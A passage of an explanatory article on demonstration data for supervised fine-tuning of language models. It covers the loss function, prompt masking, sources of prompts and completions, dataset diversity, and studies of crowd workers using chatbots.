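# Demonstration Data for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Language Models: Sources, Dataset Size and Manual Review

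## What a demonstration is and how a model learns from it

Demonstration data are pairs of a prompt and a good completion, which developers use to teach a pretrained language model how to respond. The prompt is the model's input, which can be a question, an instruction, or the conversation so far. The completion is the response that should follow. Training a model to reproduce these completions is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). It turns a model that continues text into one that answers questions and follows instructions. Developers disagree about who or what should write the completions, how many a model needs, and how much of the data people should read before training starts.

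### What a base model does

SFT starts from a base model, a language model trained only to predict text. Its developers train it on a huge corpus split into tokens (words or pieces of words), adjusting it to give high probability to the token that comes next. Given a question, a base model continues the kind of document in which that question would probably appear. The continuation may be an answer, but it may also be more questions, as in an exam paper, or a list of options, as in a quiz.

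*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives examples of how GPT-3, OpenAI's base model of the time, responded to instructions. When asked what a certain list in a short program was for, GPT-3 produced four lettered options. When asked in French for a story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, it produced three more story assignments. The researchers chose these prompts to illustrate this behavior, and GPT-3 did answer the programming question about half the time. It therefore had some of the ability but did not reliably use it to answer.

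Base models differ in how often they answer questions before any fine-tuning. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave several base models 500 maths questions and had another model judge whether each response had the form of an answer, right or wrong, or just continued the text. When given only the question, the Qwen2.5 models answered every time, while DeepSeek-V3-Base answered least often. The Llama and DeepSeek models answered more often when the question was placed inside a description of a conversation between a user and an assistant. Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen's pretraining included questions joined to their answers, and *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) similarly points to synthetic data in Qwen's pretraining. An experiment that starts from such a model may understate what demonstrations do, because the model has in effect already seen some.

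### One demonstration in full

OpenAI's *Fine-tuning best practices* gives an example conversation with a fictional chatbot. The opening system message, which tells the model how to act throughout the conversation, is "Marv is a factual chatbot that is also sarcastic." The user asks for the capital of France, and the assistant replies "Paris". The user then asks, "Can you be more sarcastic?", and the assistant replies, "Paris, as if everyone doesn't know that already." This last reply is the completion, and everything before it, including the assistant's first answer, is the prompt.

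Developers commonly store each conversation, however many turns it has, as one line of a JSONL text file. The line holds an ordered list of messages, each with a role (system, user or assistant) and its content. In OpenAI's version, an assistant message can also have a weight of 0 or 1. Marv's plain answer "Paris" has weight 0, so the model reads it as context but isn't trained to produce it. A completion can also be a function call instead of prose. OpenAI's guide to SFT has examples in which the assistant's message calls a weather function with the city filled in. OpenAI is winding down its fine-tuning service, but Hugging Face's open-source libraries use the same list of roles and contents.

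Before training, software flattens this list into a single string. A chat template adds special tokens that mark where messages begin and end and who is speaking. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* compares two models that use quite different tokens, though both are built on Mistral-7B. It also explains that a chat model is still continuing a sequence of tokens. Without the marker that opens the assistant's turn, the model may go on writing the user's message. The wrong template can do more damage. Liu and colleagues measured an average score of 38.2 on five maths benchmarks for Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the bare question, and 0.0 with an unsuitable template.

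### The loss, with an example

Training makes the demonstrated completion more probable. For a prompt x and a completion with tokens y₁, y₂, … the loss, which training tries to reduce, is

L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the model gives to each token of the completion, given the prompt and the completion's earlier tokens. Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, give this as the standard form, averaged over the dataset. Pretraining uses the same kind of loss; SFT applies it to chosen text.

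In this example, the prompt is "What colour is the sky?", the completion is "It looks blue", and each word counts as one token. The logarithms are natural.

| Token | Probability | Contribution to the loss | Upward push on the token's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| It | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.5 |
| looks | 0.2 | 1.61 | 0.8 |
| blue | 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.1 |

The probability of the whole completion is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.09, so the loss is −log(0.09), or about 2.41. Training software usually reports the average loss per token, which is 0.80 here.

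The last column shows what an update changes. At each position the model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (Xie, Ban and colleagues, 2026) gives the gradient on each score as the predicted probability minus the target, which is 1 for the demonstrated token and 0 for all others. An update moves each score in the opposite direction to its gradient, so it pushes the score for "looks" up by 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. If "is" had probability 0.7 at that position and one other word had the remaining 0.1, the update pushes their scores down by 0.7 and 0.1. A step of exactly this size would raise the probability of "looks" from 0.20 to about 0.50 and lower that of "is" from 0.70 to about 0.39.

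Real training steps are far smaller, and they change the model's weights instead of changing the scores directly. Because the model uses the same weights for every prompt, training on one question also changes its answers to others.

*Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) writes the gradient differently, as the gradient of each token's probability divided by that probability. In the example, this division multiplies the three tokens' probability gradients by 2, 5 and 1.1. The two forms are equivalent, and in both the token with the lowest probability has the most influence.

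### Imitation of everything

The update also made "It is blue" less likely, even though it would have been just as good an answer. Xie and colleagues criticize standard SFT for treating every token in the data as the one correct choice, when most prompts allow many good wordings and some of the tokens are mistakes.

The formula doesn't measure whether a completion is true, useful or polite. If a completion contains a wrong date or a fawning first sentence, the update makes those tokens more probable, just as it does the others. An error may even produce an unusually large update, because a token that a broadly trained base model would not have chosen starts from a low probability. OpenAI's advice to developers follows from this. If a fine-tuned model promises to schedule meetings when it can't, they should check whether the training examples make similar promises.

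Several methods reduce how strongly training raises the probability of improbable tokens. But a low probability may indicate either a typing error or exactly what the demonstration was meant to teach. Xie and colleagues give the demonstrated token more weight when the model already assigns it a higher probability, and fill the rest of the target partly from a second model's predictions. Their method beat the alternatives in all ten combinations of model and reasoning dataset that they tried, though it needs a good second model.

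Yu and colleagues list exposure bias as another limit. During training, the earlier tokens always come from the demonstration, but in use they come from the model itself, including any mistakes. The demonstrations may never have shown how to continue from such text.

### Why trainers mask the prompt

The model reads the prompt, but developers usually mask its tokens so that the sum in the loss covers only the completion. Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer*, a standard tool, does this by default for prompt–completion data, giving the excluded tokens the label −100. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual reasons for masking: the model should learn to write the reply, not the user's question, and loss on the prompt wastes training signal and can lead the model to memorise prompts.

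In a conversation, several messages may count towards the loss. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023) encodes the conversation as one sequence and takes the loss on every assistant message. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), an open training recipe from Amazon, also uses records of agents, which are models that use tools over many steps. It cuts these records so that each completed response becomes its own example, and it masks whatever the tools returned. After masking, 27.0 billion of the recipe's 44.5 billion tokens (60.8%) count towards the loss. Mathematics and coding-agent data make up only 18.8% of the 9.01 million examples but 49.1% of the tokens that count.

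Fully masking the prompt may not be the best choice, at least for some data. Huerta-Enochian and Ko (2024), in *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, found that a small weight on prompt tokens, between 0.01 and 0.5, improved results on multiple-choice and short-answer tests when the training completions were short. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions*, gave prompt tokens full weight and saw the largest gains when prompts were long and completions were short, or when there were few examples. They attributed the gains to less overfitting.

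In the largest of these studies, *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2025) trained 525 models, using five base models, three datasets and 35 combinations of prompt weight and completion weight. The usual setting never had the best average score, and the best setting beat it by 6.55% on average. This somewhat overstates the advantage, because the best of 35 settings was chosen on the same benchmarks used to compare it with the usual one. The gains also ranged from under 1% to about 20% depending on the model and dataset. Giving prompts and completions equal full weight was best for only one of the 15 pairs of model and dataset, so the results support using a partial weight rather than removing masking.

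### Comparisons, graded attempts and the order of training

Demonstrations are one of several kinds of data used after pretraining. Ouyang and colleagues also asked labellers, the people paid to write and rate training examples, to rank four to nine responses to the same prompt. They trained a separate reward model on pairs of responses from each ranking with the loss −log σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ is the score of the preferred response, r₂ is the score of the other, and σ converts the difference into a probability. They then trained the language model to produce responses that the reward model scored highly. A ranking shows which responses are better, but all of them may be poor. A demonstration gives the model a complete response to copy but no information about the alternatives.

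In reinforcement learning (RL) with automatic grading, the dataset contains prompts and a way to check responses, such as a known answer or a set of software tests. *Select and Improve* (2026) explains that SFT maximises the log-probability of the responses in the dataset, whereas RL maximises the expected reward of responses that the model generates. The model can therefore find its own wording in RL, but, as Liu and colleagues point out, it cannot learn if none of its attempts succeed.

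Rejection sampling is a borderline case. Developers generate several completions, keep those that pass a check, and train on them with the SFT loss. The kept completions are demonstrations, even though a grader selected them, because the model is still given a fixed text to reproduce.

SFT normally comes between pretraining and these other stages. Ouyang and colleagues used demonstrations first, then rankings, then RL. Chang and colleagues follow SFT with seven RL stages, which broadly move from rewards that are hard to cheat, such as checked maths answers, to a judge's preferences. Their SFT stage has to establish broad ability and a stable format that the automatic checkers can read. SFT contributed much more than formatting. Before any RL, the model scored 90.8 on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, against 84.2 for the official release built on the same base model. It scored lower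 than that release on the science test GPQA, at 68.2 against 73.9.

The place of SFT in training varies. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the model Liu and colleagues studied, went straight from pretraining to RL. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a round of SFT after RL to address gaps found in testing. For the largest model, this round used 330 billion tokens.

### Measuring the result

An epoch is one full pass through the training set; Chang and colleagues trained for three epochs. Validation loss is the loss on demonstrations held out from training. If it rises while the training loss still falls, the model is overfitting, meaning it is memorising its examples instead of learning something general. But validation loss measures how well the model predicts the exact wording of the held-out demonstrations, and a good response may be worded differently. Ouyang and colleagues found that validation loss rose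 after the first epoch while human ratings kept improving with further training.

Benchmark accuracy is the share of questions with known answers that a model gets right. Win rate is how often a judge, human or model, prefers one model's response to another's. Figures from Shi and colleagues for Llama-2-7B show that the two measures can be almost unrelated. LIMA is a curated set of 1,030 demonstrations, and Llama-2-Chat is the developer's own chat version of the model.

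| Model | Mean score on 18 standard tasks | Win rate against text-davinci-003 | Win rate against GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49.32 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Base model after SFT on LIMA | 48.79 | 33.06% | 2.58% |
| Llama-2-Chat | 49.15 | 79.04% | 6.48% |

SFT on LIMA did not improve the base model's scores on the standard tasks, but it raised the model's win rate against text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, from almost zero to a third. The same LIMA-trained model won under 3% of comparisons against GPT-4 when a newer version of GPT-4 was the judge. Win rates from different opponents and judges are therefore not comparable.

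## Where the prompts come from

A dataset's prompt distribution is the kinds of request it contains and how common each kind is. If a share qₖ of the training examples are requests of kind k, and the model's average loss on them is Lₖ, then training reduces the sum of qₖLₖ over all kinds. Users care about the sum of pₖLₖ, where pₖ is the share of their own requests that are of kind k. If a kind of request is common in use but nearly absent from the training set, any improvement on it has to transfer from other kinds. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, saw their model sometimes follow instructions in other languages, although over 96% of its data was in English. But this transfer is unreliable, so developers try to train on prompts like the ones they expect users to send.

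The mix of prompts needn't exactly match the requests users send. Developers may want extra examples of a rare request if a bad answer would do harm or if the base model handles it poorly.

### Labellers first, then users

Real prompts are hard to get before a useful model exists. When Ouyang and colleagues began work on InstructGPT, their instruction-following versions of GPT-3, people seldom gave GPT-3 plain instructions. They typed text for it to continue, such as the first two entries in a list of baby names. The team therefore asked labellers to write prompts, in three forms:

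- **Plain:** the labeller made up any task, while keeping the tasks varied.
- **Few-shot:** the labeller wrote an instruction, such as giving the sentiment of a tweet, along with several queries and their answers. From K pairs the team made K training examples. Each asked the model to answer one query and showed the other K − 1 pairs in the prompt.
- **Use-case:** the labeller wrote prompts for uses that people had described when applying for access to OpenAI's API, its paid service for developers. Another labeller had first reworded the applications as vague tasks, to keep the applicants anonymous.

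OpenAI trained a first model on this data and released it in early 2021. The team then collected prompts from people trying the model in the Playground, a web page for experimenting with OpenAI's models. Whenever users switched to an InstructGPT model, OpenAI alerted them that it might train on their prompts. The team took no data from customers using the API in their own products.

The team then removed prompts that shared a long opening with another prompt and kept at most 200 per user (an appendix gives the limit as roughly 200 per organisation). It filtered personal information out of the training prompts. It put all of a user's prompts into the same split (training, validation or test) because one customer may send the same template hundreds of times with different contents. A random split would put near-copies in both the training and test sets and make the test too easy.

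Labellers wrote 11,295 of the 12,725 SFT training prompts (89%), and customers wrote the other 1,430. The labellers thought of fewer than 11,295 separate tasks, because the team made several prompts from one few-shot instruction by showing different sets of example pairs. Customers supplied most of the training prompts for the later stages (26,584 of 33,207 for ranking and all 31,144 for RL).

### Public chat logs

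Most companies keep their users' conversations private, so the main public alternatives are logs that researchers collect themselves. The best known is *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024), which offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to anyone who agreed to share their conversations. In about a year, it collected 1.04 million conversations in 68 languages from roughly 205,000 IP addresses. User messages averaged 296 tokens, compared with 20 in Alpaca, a set of 52,000 model-generated prompts, though some extremely long messages raise WildChat's average.

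WildChat users had to consent twice. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) quotes the second notice: "By clicking OK, I agree that my data may be published or shared." Zhao and colleagues then used software to remove names, phone numbers, email addresses and similar details in ten languages, and they replaced IP addresses with hashes. They acknowledge that researchers could still use the hashes and browser details to link one person's conversations. Such filters also miss some private information. *Trust No Bot* (2024) reports deeply personal disclosures in WildChat, and its researchers notified the dataset's maintainers. A user's consent also doesn't cover the other people they write about.

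Similar problems arise when companies train on their own logs. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), a study of leading developers' privacy policies, concluded that these companies train on chats unless they explicitly say otherwise. Only Microsoft's policy described removing identifying details from chats before training.

Chat logs record real use, but only by the people who used that particular service. WildChat's service needed no account and had looser limits than ordinary ChatGPT, which may have attracted people whom ChatGPT excluded or who wanted prohibited content. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) compared WildChat with conversations from about 12,000 randomly sampled users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot. Among people who used each service on ten days or fewer, 21.6% of WildChat conversations were about creative writing, compared with 3.5% of Copilot conversations.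 For programming, the figures were 14.5% and 5.1%. Overall, WildChat users most resembled Copilot's heaviest users.

Copilot isn't a neutral standard either, because it belongs to a search engine and about half to three-fifths of its requests were simple factual lookups. "Real use" means use of a particular product at a particular time, so a developer has to decide which product the model is for.

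### Datasets rewritten as instructions

Another large supply of prompts came from datasets that natural language processing researchers had built before chatbots became popular. These datasets pair inputs with known answers for tasks such as translation and sentiment classification. A template can turn each entry into a demonstration. For example, a film review labeled "positive" becomes the question "Is this review positive or negative?" followed by the review, with "positive" as the completion. FLAN and T0 are two large collections of this kind. They are cheap to build because the datasets already contain the answers.

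Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned the largest GPT-3 model separately on FLAN and T0, using about a million examples from each. Both new models did better than plain GPT-3 on prompts from API customers. But against their SFT model, which was trained on only about 13,000 demonstrations, the FLAN model won 29.8% of comparisons and the T0 model 26.8%.

The researchers give two reasons. First, public datasets tend to cover tasks that software can score easily, such as classification and question answering, but these two made up only about 18% of what customers asked for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. Second, it is hard to make such datasets as varied as users' inputs.

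This is good evidence that a few thousand better examples can be more useful than a million of the wrong kind. It is weaker evidence about prompts alone, because the completions changed too, and many dataset answers are a single label or a short phrase. Another limitation is that the judges were labellers from the same project that had produced the SFT demonstrations.

A test with dataset-style tasks gave the opposite ranking. In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) tested models on 119 unseen tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, another collection of rewritten datasets. They scored answers by ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a reference answer. GPT-3 scored 49.5 after fine-tuning on 50,000 examples from the collection's training tasks, while an early InstructGPT model scored 40.8. Wang and colleagues credit the similarity in style and format between the training and test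 instructions. Together, the two experiments suggest that training data should match how the model will be used, and that rewritten datasets are a poor choice only if users want something else. Ouyang and colleagues expected the broadest model to need both kinds of data.

### Prompts from a model

Self-Instruct, the method that Wang and colleagues' paper introduced, needs very little human writing. It uses a base model, in this case GPT-3, to invent tasks:

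1. The pool starts with 175 tasks that the researchers and their labmates wrote. A program draws eight instructions from the pool, six by people and two by the model, and GPT-3 continues with new ones.
2. GPT-3 decides whether each new instruction is a classification task, after seeing 31 worked examples of this decision.
3. For most tasks, GPT-3 writes an input and then an output. For classification it first writes the possible labels, and then an input to fit each label. With the usual order it favoured one label. When the task was to detect grammar errors, for instance, it usually wrote grammatical sentences.
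4. A filter rejects any instruction whose ROUGE-L overlap with one already in the pool is 0.7 or more, along with tasks that mention things like images. It also removes duplicate examples and inputs with conflicting outputs. The surviving tasks join the pool, and the process repeats.

This produced 52,445 instructions and 82,439 input–output examples. One of the researchers checked a sample of 200. The instruction described a valid task in 92% of cases, but the output was correct and acceptable in only 58%, and every part of the example was valid in 54%. GPT-3 was much better at generating tasks than at completing them, which is a reason to get the completions from another source. Training on this flawed data still raised GPT-3's score on the 119 tasks from 6.8 to 39.9, slightly above the 37.9 it reached after training on 50,000 examples from T0's training data.

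The overlap filter compares wording, so the same request can pass many times with different numbers or names. Xu, Samia and Liu (2026), in *DS2-Instruct*, tried a version of Self-Instruct on mathematics and got prompts that clustered around "Calculate", "Solve" and "Find". In their alternative, a model lists keywords for a field, from basic to specialist, and then writes questions about them at six levels of difficulty, from recalling a fact to creating something new. Mistral-7B averaged 37.8% on seven benchmarks when trained on 6,000 of these examples, against 20.3% with the same number from Self-Instruct. Qwen2.5-7B, a much stronger model to begin with, rose only from 51.7% to 55.0%. The new method also discards questions that get inconsistent answers, so the wider range of prompts explains only part of the gain.

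In a narrow field, generated data may not help at all. *Comparison of techniques for fine-tuning open-weight models for entity extraction* (2026) tested models on extracting details about brain haemorrhages from radiology reports. Models trained on synthetic data did not beat the untuned model at any dataset size, even though the generator was given real reports as examples. A model trained on 2,000 examples of GPT-4o's outputs matched GPT-4o. The researchers suggest that the synthetic data may have missed unusual cases, but their test set had too few of these to check.

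### Prompts for existing documents

Prompts can also be written to fit existing completions. In *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a model on a small set of demonstrations and had it write instructions that existing web documents could answer. The same model then selected the best pairs for the next round of training. Because a person wrote each completion, the model's mistakes mainly affect the prompt. However, few web pages read like replies to a request.

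Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch (2026), in *FineInstructions*, scaled this idea up to more than a billion pairs. They began with about 21.5 million queries from chat logs, search engines, forums and other sources. After filtering these, they used a small model to turn about 18 million of them into templates by replacing the specific parts with gaps, as in "Compare and contrast [entity A] and [entity B]". For each web document, a search found six templates that fit. Another model filled the gaps and picked out an answer, at least 80% of which had to be text from the document. A judge model then scored the pairs, and they kept those that scored at least 4 out of 5.

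The pairs from the larger of the two document collections used 4.3 million templates, and no template accounted for more than 0.09% of the pairs. The templates' sources were less balanced, with about half of the pairs using templates from GooAQ, a set of search-engine questions, and only about 6% using templates from WildChat.

Patel and colleagues used the data for pretraining, in place of ordinary documents. A model with 1.8 billion parameters scored 33.0% on MixEval, a mixture of standard test questions, compared with 24.0% for one trained on the original documents. Some of that gap may reflect practice at answering questions, since the model trained on the original documents had no SFT. The strongest rival method, which also turns documents into questions and answers, is a better comparison and scored 27.1%. Older methods often produced questions that make no sense without the document,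 such as "What club does Helen like?". Templates from real queries avoid this problem.

### A large but repetitive set

Prompt diversity means how many kinds of request a set contains and how evenly the examples are spread among them. One measure is the chance that two randomly drawn prompts are of the same kind. A set of 1,000 prompts might have 901 that ask for a translation and 99 that each ask for something different. It has 100 kinds of request, but two randomly drawn prompts would both be translations about 81% of the time. Adding 10,000 more translation prompts would make the set larger but less diverse.

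WildChat-4.8M, a later version of WildChat, has spikes of activity in which programs, rather than people chatting, seem to have sent the same request repeatedly. Hicke and Tomlinson counted a conversation as templated if at least 100 conversations shared its first 500 characters. Templated conversations made up 39% of the dataset, and the ten most common templates accounted for over 15%. The most common, at 6.3%, was an instruction to play a character in a group chat for the game Blockman Go. These conversations are all real use, so a dataset that resembles real use isn't necessarily diverse.

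Removing exact duplicates would barely help, because the text after the shared opening varies. But keeping only one example per template may be too strict. Another common template asks for a description in Russian of a film the user names. Thousands of examples from this template teach the model about many films but only one kind of request, so they are repetitive if the developer wants to teach skill with instructions rather than knowledge of films.

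A set of prompts with no duplicates can still contain too many of one kind. In *ALMA*, Yasunaga, Shamis and colleagues (2024) generated 100 million unique prompts from 5,000 examples and found too many everyday requests, such as planning a three-day trip to Seattle, and too few long or specialised ones. They grouped the prompts into a million clusters by similarity and, for each round of training, drew one prompt from each of 50,000 clusters. Models trained this way averaged 7.89 on five automatically scored benchmarks, compared with 7.79 for models trained on 50,000 random prompts. The gain was small overall but larger on the benchmarks with harder and longer prompts. The random sample also had no exact duplicates, so the comparison tested a fairly mild case of repetition.

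### How current models mix the sources

Recent open models combine most of these sources. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes an SFT mix that includes WildChat prompts and new prompts for science, tool use and following precise instructions. Its developers kept prompts from older datasets but replaced completions by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with new ones from GPT-4.1. A good prompt can therefore outlast several generations of completions. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which reuses the mix, lists the number of examples from each source. These are some of the parts, as shares of about 2.1 million:

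| Part of the mix | Examples | Share |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 302,406 | 14% |
| Tool use | 227,579 | 11% |
| Python programming | 186,345 | 9% |
| Precise instruction following | 136,833 | 7% |
| Science | 99,268 | 5% |
| OpenAssistant (volunteers' conversations) | 7,132 | 0.3% |

The largest of these parts comes from real users, but it is only a seventh of the whole. Developers also use real prompts as starting points for synthetic data. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) began its synthetic conversations with heavily filtered WildChat prompts and kept at most three identical prompts from each cluster of similar ones.

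*Motif 3* (2026) describes a data mix drawn mainly from Nemotron, an existing family of open datasets, along with other collected and synthetic data. For tasks that take many steps, its developers also trained a preliminary model, looked at where its failed attempts went wrong, generated related situations, and obtained corrected actions for them. These prompts are chosen to address the model's weaknesses instead of to match how often users make each kind of request, which makes sense when a single bad decision can ruin a long task.

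## Completions written by people

The most direct way to get a completion is to show a person a prompt and ask for a good answer. OpenAI's labellers wrote the completions for InstructGPT this way.

### What a labeller does

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. Candidates first took a screening test with four parts:

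1. They flagged sensitive text, meaning anything likely to provoke strong negative feelings. The researchers had flagged the same text and measured how often the two sets of flags agreed.
2. They ranked several model responses to the same prompt, and the researchers again compared the results with their own.
3. They answered a few sensitive prompts that needed a nuanced reply. The researchers rated each answer from 1 to 7.
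4. They named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. OpenAI could not legally hire by demographic group, but it wanted a team that could cover many areas between them.

The researchers aimed for at least 75% agreement on the first two parts and an average of 6 out of 7 on the third, but they did not apply these cutoffs strictly, and their final choice was subjective. Only the third part tested whether a candidate could write a demonstration, and it used only sensitive prompts, which made up 0.9% of the SFT training set. The test therefore selected people much more for their judgement about sensitive content than for general knowledge or clear writing.

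New labellers went through onboarding, received detailed instructions for each task, and could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room. To write a demonstration, a labeller read the prompt, worked out what its author probably wanted and wrote the response, skipping the task if it was very unclear. The instructions for training data put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness, but those for the final evaluation reversed this order. The rules therefore allowed a labeller to help with a doubtful request in a demonstration but required the same answer to be marked down in the evaluation. The researchers also amended the instructions during the project, so early and late examples followed slightly different rules.

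Most of the resulting completions were short. They averaged 38 tokens on prompts the labellers wrote themselves, where half had 18 or fewer, and 88 tokens on customers' prompts. In a voluntary survey, all 19 labellers who replied found the instructions clear and 17 thought the pay was fair, though about a third called the work repetitive.

### Why agreement is measured on rankings

Ouyang and colleagues report that their labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. This figure is for rankings of model responses, not written demonstrations. The researchers compare it with 73% in an earlier project, where people chose the better of two summaries. Two people choosing at random from a pair would agree half the time, so 73% is well above chance but leaves a good deal of disagreement. A second group of labellers, who had not taken the screening test, agreed slightly more often (77.3%).

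No similar agreement percentage exists for written completions. Two people asked for a story about a wise frog may write equally good stories without sharing a single sentence. For this reason, Pęzik, Żarnecki and colleagues (2025), in *The PLLuM Instruction Corpus*, chose not to calculate agreement when building demonstrations for PLLuM, a family of Polish language models funded by Poland's digital ministry. They considered such scores unsuitable for tasks like writing emails and relied on training and review instead.

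### Volunteers, staff and trained employees

PLLuM's developers employed their writers, but other projects have used volunteers or a company's existing staff. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes a public dataset that volunteers wrote through a website. Databricks, a data software company, asked its employees to write the dataset for its Dolly 2.0 model.

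| | OpenAssistant | Dolly | PLLuM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writers | Over 13,500 volunteers | Thousands of employees | Over 50 graduates with employment contracts |
| Human-written data | 152,867 messages | About 15,000 prompt–completion pairs | 47,295 items, 38,106 of them used in training |
| Languages | 35, mostly English and Spanish | English | Polish, with some Ukrainian, Lithuanian, Russian and Belarusian |
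| Preparation | Written guidelines | Short guidelines with examples | Four weeks of training |
| Checking | Other volunteers and moderators | Colleagues could edit entries | A senior annotator reviewed every item |

The sizes count different things. OpenAssistant's total includes the user's side of each conversation, and fewer than 70,000 of its messages are assistant replies.

The OpenAssistant website split the work into small tasks. A volunteer could write an opening prompt, reply as the assistant, reply as the user, label a message for faults and quality, or rank several replies. The messages form trees, in which each message can have several alternative replies and any path down from the opening prompt is a conversation. Volunteers earned points for each task, and a reply earned more if others ranked it highly. The site removed messages that several people had marked as spam. A "Trollboard"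 listing the users with the most complaints helped the small group of moderators oversee thousands of volunteers.

Because volunteers chose their own tasks, some tasks attracted far more people than others. Writing prompts was so popular that the site held a lottery to decide which prompts to continue. Answering them took longer and often required research. Of the 66,497 conversation trees, 52,159 (78%) never got beyond the opening prompt. A few enthusiasts wrote a large share of the data, and most survey respondents were young men. Kilcher and colleagues acknowledge that some volunteers may have used automated tools to enter text.

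Models trained on this data gave mixed results. Falcon-40B's average score on standard tasks rose from 72.29 to 74.04 after training on only the top-ranked conversations. Pythia-12B, a weaker base model, stayed at about 60.3. The tuned Falcon model had a higher chatbot rating than ChatGPT (1,192 against 1,110) but scored 0.26 on OpenAI's set of evaluations, where ChatGPT scored 0.87. Adding other instruction datasets raised the Falcon model's evaluation score to 0.44 but lowered its chatbot rating to 1,053.

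Databricks had a legal reason for asking its staff to write training data. It had trained the first version of Dolly on output from ChatGPT, and OpenAI's terms forbid using such output to train competing models. In Tech Brew's *Why Databricks tapped its entire workforce to write training data for a ChatGPT rival* (2023), the company's chief executive, Ali Ghodsi, describes a "gamified" process that rewarded employees for writing examples and improving those of their colleagues. The examples covered eight categories, seven of them from OpenAI's work on InstructGPT. Employees could not use generative AI or any website except Wikipedia. Halfway through, they could also answer their colleagues' questions, but only those they could reasonably expect to answer correctly.

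Databricks kept the guidelines short so that more people would finish, and warned that writers might have followed the task less strictly as a result. A later revision of the dataset corrects a basic error by removing entries in which the response is identical to the instruction. Ghodsi acknowledged that the writers were mostly men at a technology company, with "very few doctors, very few musicians".

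PLLuM's developers spent much more effort on each writer. Most writers had a degree in linguistics or another humanities subject, while those who wrote technical examples had studied computer science. They met weekly, and the senior annotators who reviewed their work all had doctorates. The guidelines cover details such as when to use bold text, how to avoid revealing a grammatical gender, and how to answer a question like whether coffee is better than tea (the model should stay neutral). Prompts may be informal or untidy, but responses must be in correct, formal Polish unless the task calls for another style.

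This produced a more uniform dataset, but from a narrow group of writers. It also made the developers responsible for many small choices about how a model should speak, which OpenAssistant had largely left to its volunteers' votes. The first release contains 1,278 items, so the public can inspect only part of the dataset.

### Labellers who use chatbots

People asked to write completions may submit text from a chatbot instead. Several researchers have measured how often online workers use chatbots when they are supposed to write something themselves.

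Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk a dollar to summarise a medical abstract in about 100 words. They trained a classifier on human summaries written before ChatGPT and on summaries generated by ChatGPT, then applied it to the workers' summaries. They also recorded keystrokes to check the classifier, which correctly labelled as human all five summaries that workers had typed without pasting. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, repeated the task on Prolific, a platform aimed at researchers.

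In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) used a five-minute survey about drones. They flagged people who copied the questions and pasted in text from elsewhere, who pasted something for every open question, or who admitted to using AI.

| Platform | Date | Task | Estimated AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk | June 2023 | Summary | 33–46% of 46 summaries |
| Prolific | July 2023 | Summary | 33–35% of 168 summaries |
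| Prolific | July–August 2025 | Survey | 8% of 50 people |
| Mechanical Turk | July–August 2025 | Survey | 84% of 49 people |

These figures don't show a trend, because the tasks and detection methods changed between 2023 and 2025. The gap between the two platforms in 2025 is more informative, since Xu and Malkin gave both groups the same survey. Even so, 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, so some may have been working together or been one person with several accounts.

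Preventing AI use proved difficult. In a second experiment on Prolific, Veselovsky and colleagues assigned 720 people to nine conditions. Without restrictions, the estimated rate of AI use was 27.6%. It fell to 15.9% when the researchers directly asked people not to use AI and showed the abstract as an image, which is harder to copy. Asking for a summary "in your own words" had little effect. When Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, at least 27.5% of participants still appeared to use AI, and 29.4% gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policy.

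On Prolific, the summaries that the classifier labelled as AI-written kept more of the abstracts' key terms than the others did (40.1% compared with 31.2%), but they also resembled one another much more closely. They might satisfy a developer who just wants accurate completions, but not one who is paying for varied writing or for text written without an existing model's help.

None of these studies covered people hired to write demonstrations. Employees with regular meetings and a reviewer who knows their work probably behave differently from strangers earning a dollar per task. But even in a careful project, data labelled "human-written" can include text that a model helped to write. PLLuM's programmers could consult a response from Mixtral, an open model, if they checked the code and the language thoroughly. For some of the corpus's dialogues, early PLLuM models wrote responses that annotators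 then corrected. Pęzik and colleagues list all of this data as "organic", their term for human-authored.

Veselovsky and colleagues ask whether text written with a spellchecker counts as synthetic. It seems reasonable not to count it, because the person still chose what to say. If a labeller pastes in a chatbot's answer without reading it, the model wrote the completion. An answer that a model drafted and an expert corrected falls somewhere in between, and the dataset's documentation should describe it that way.

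### Answers written for someone else

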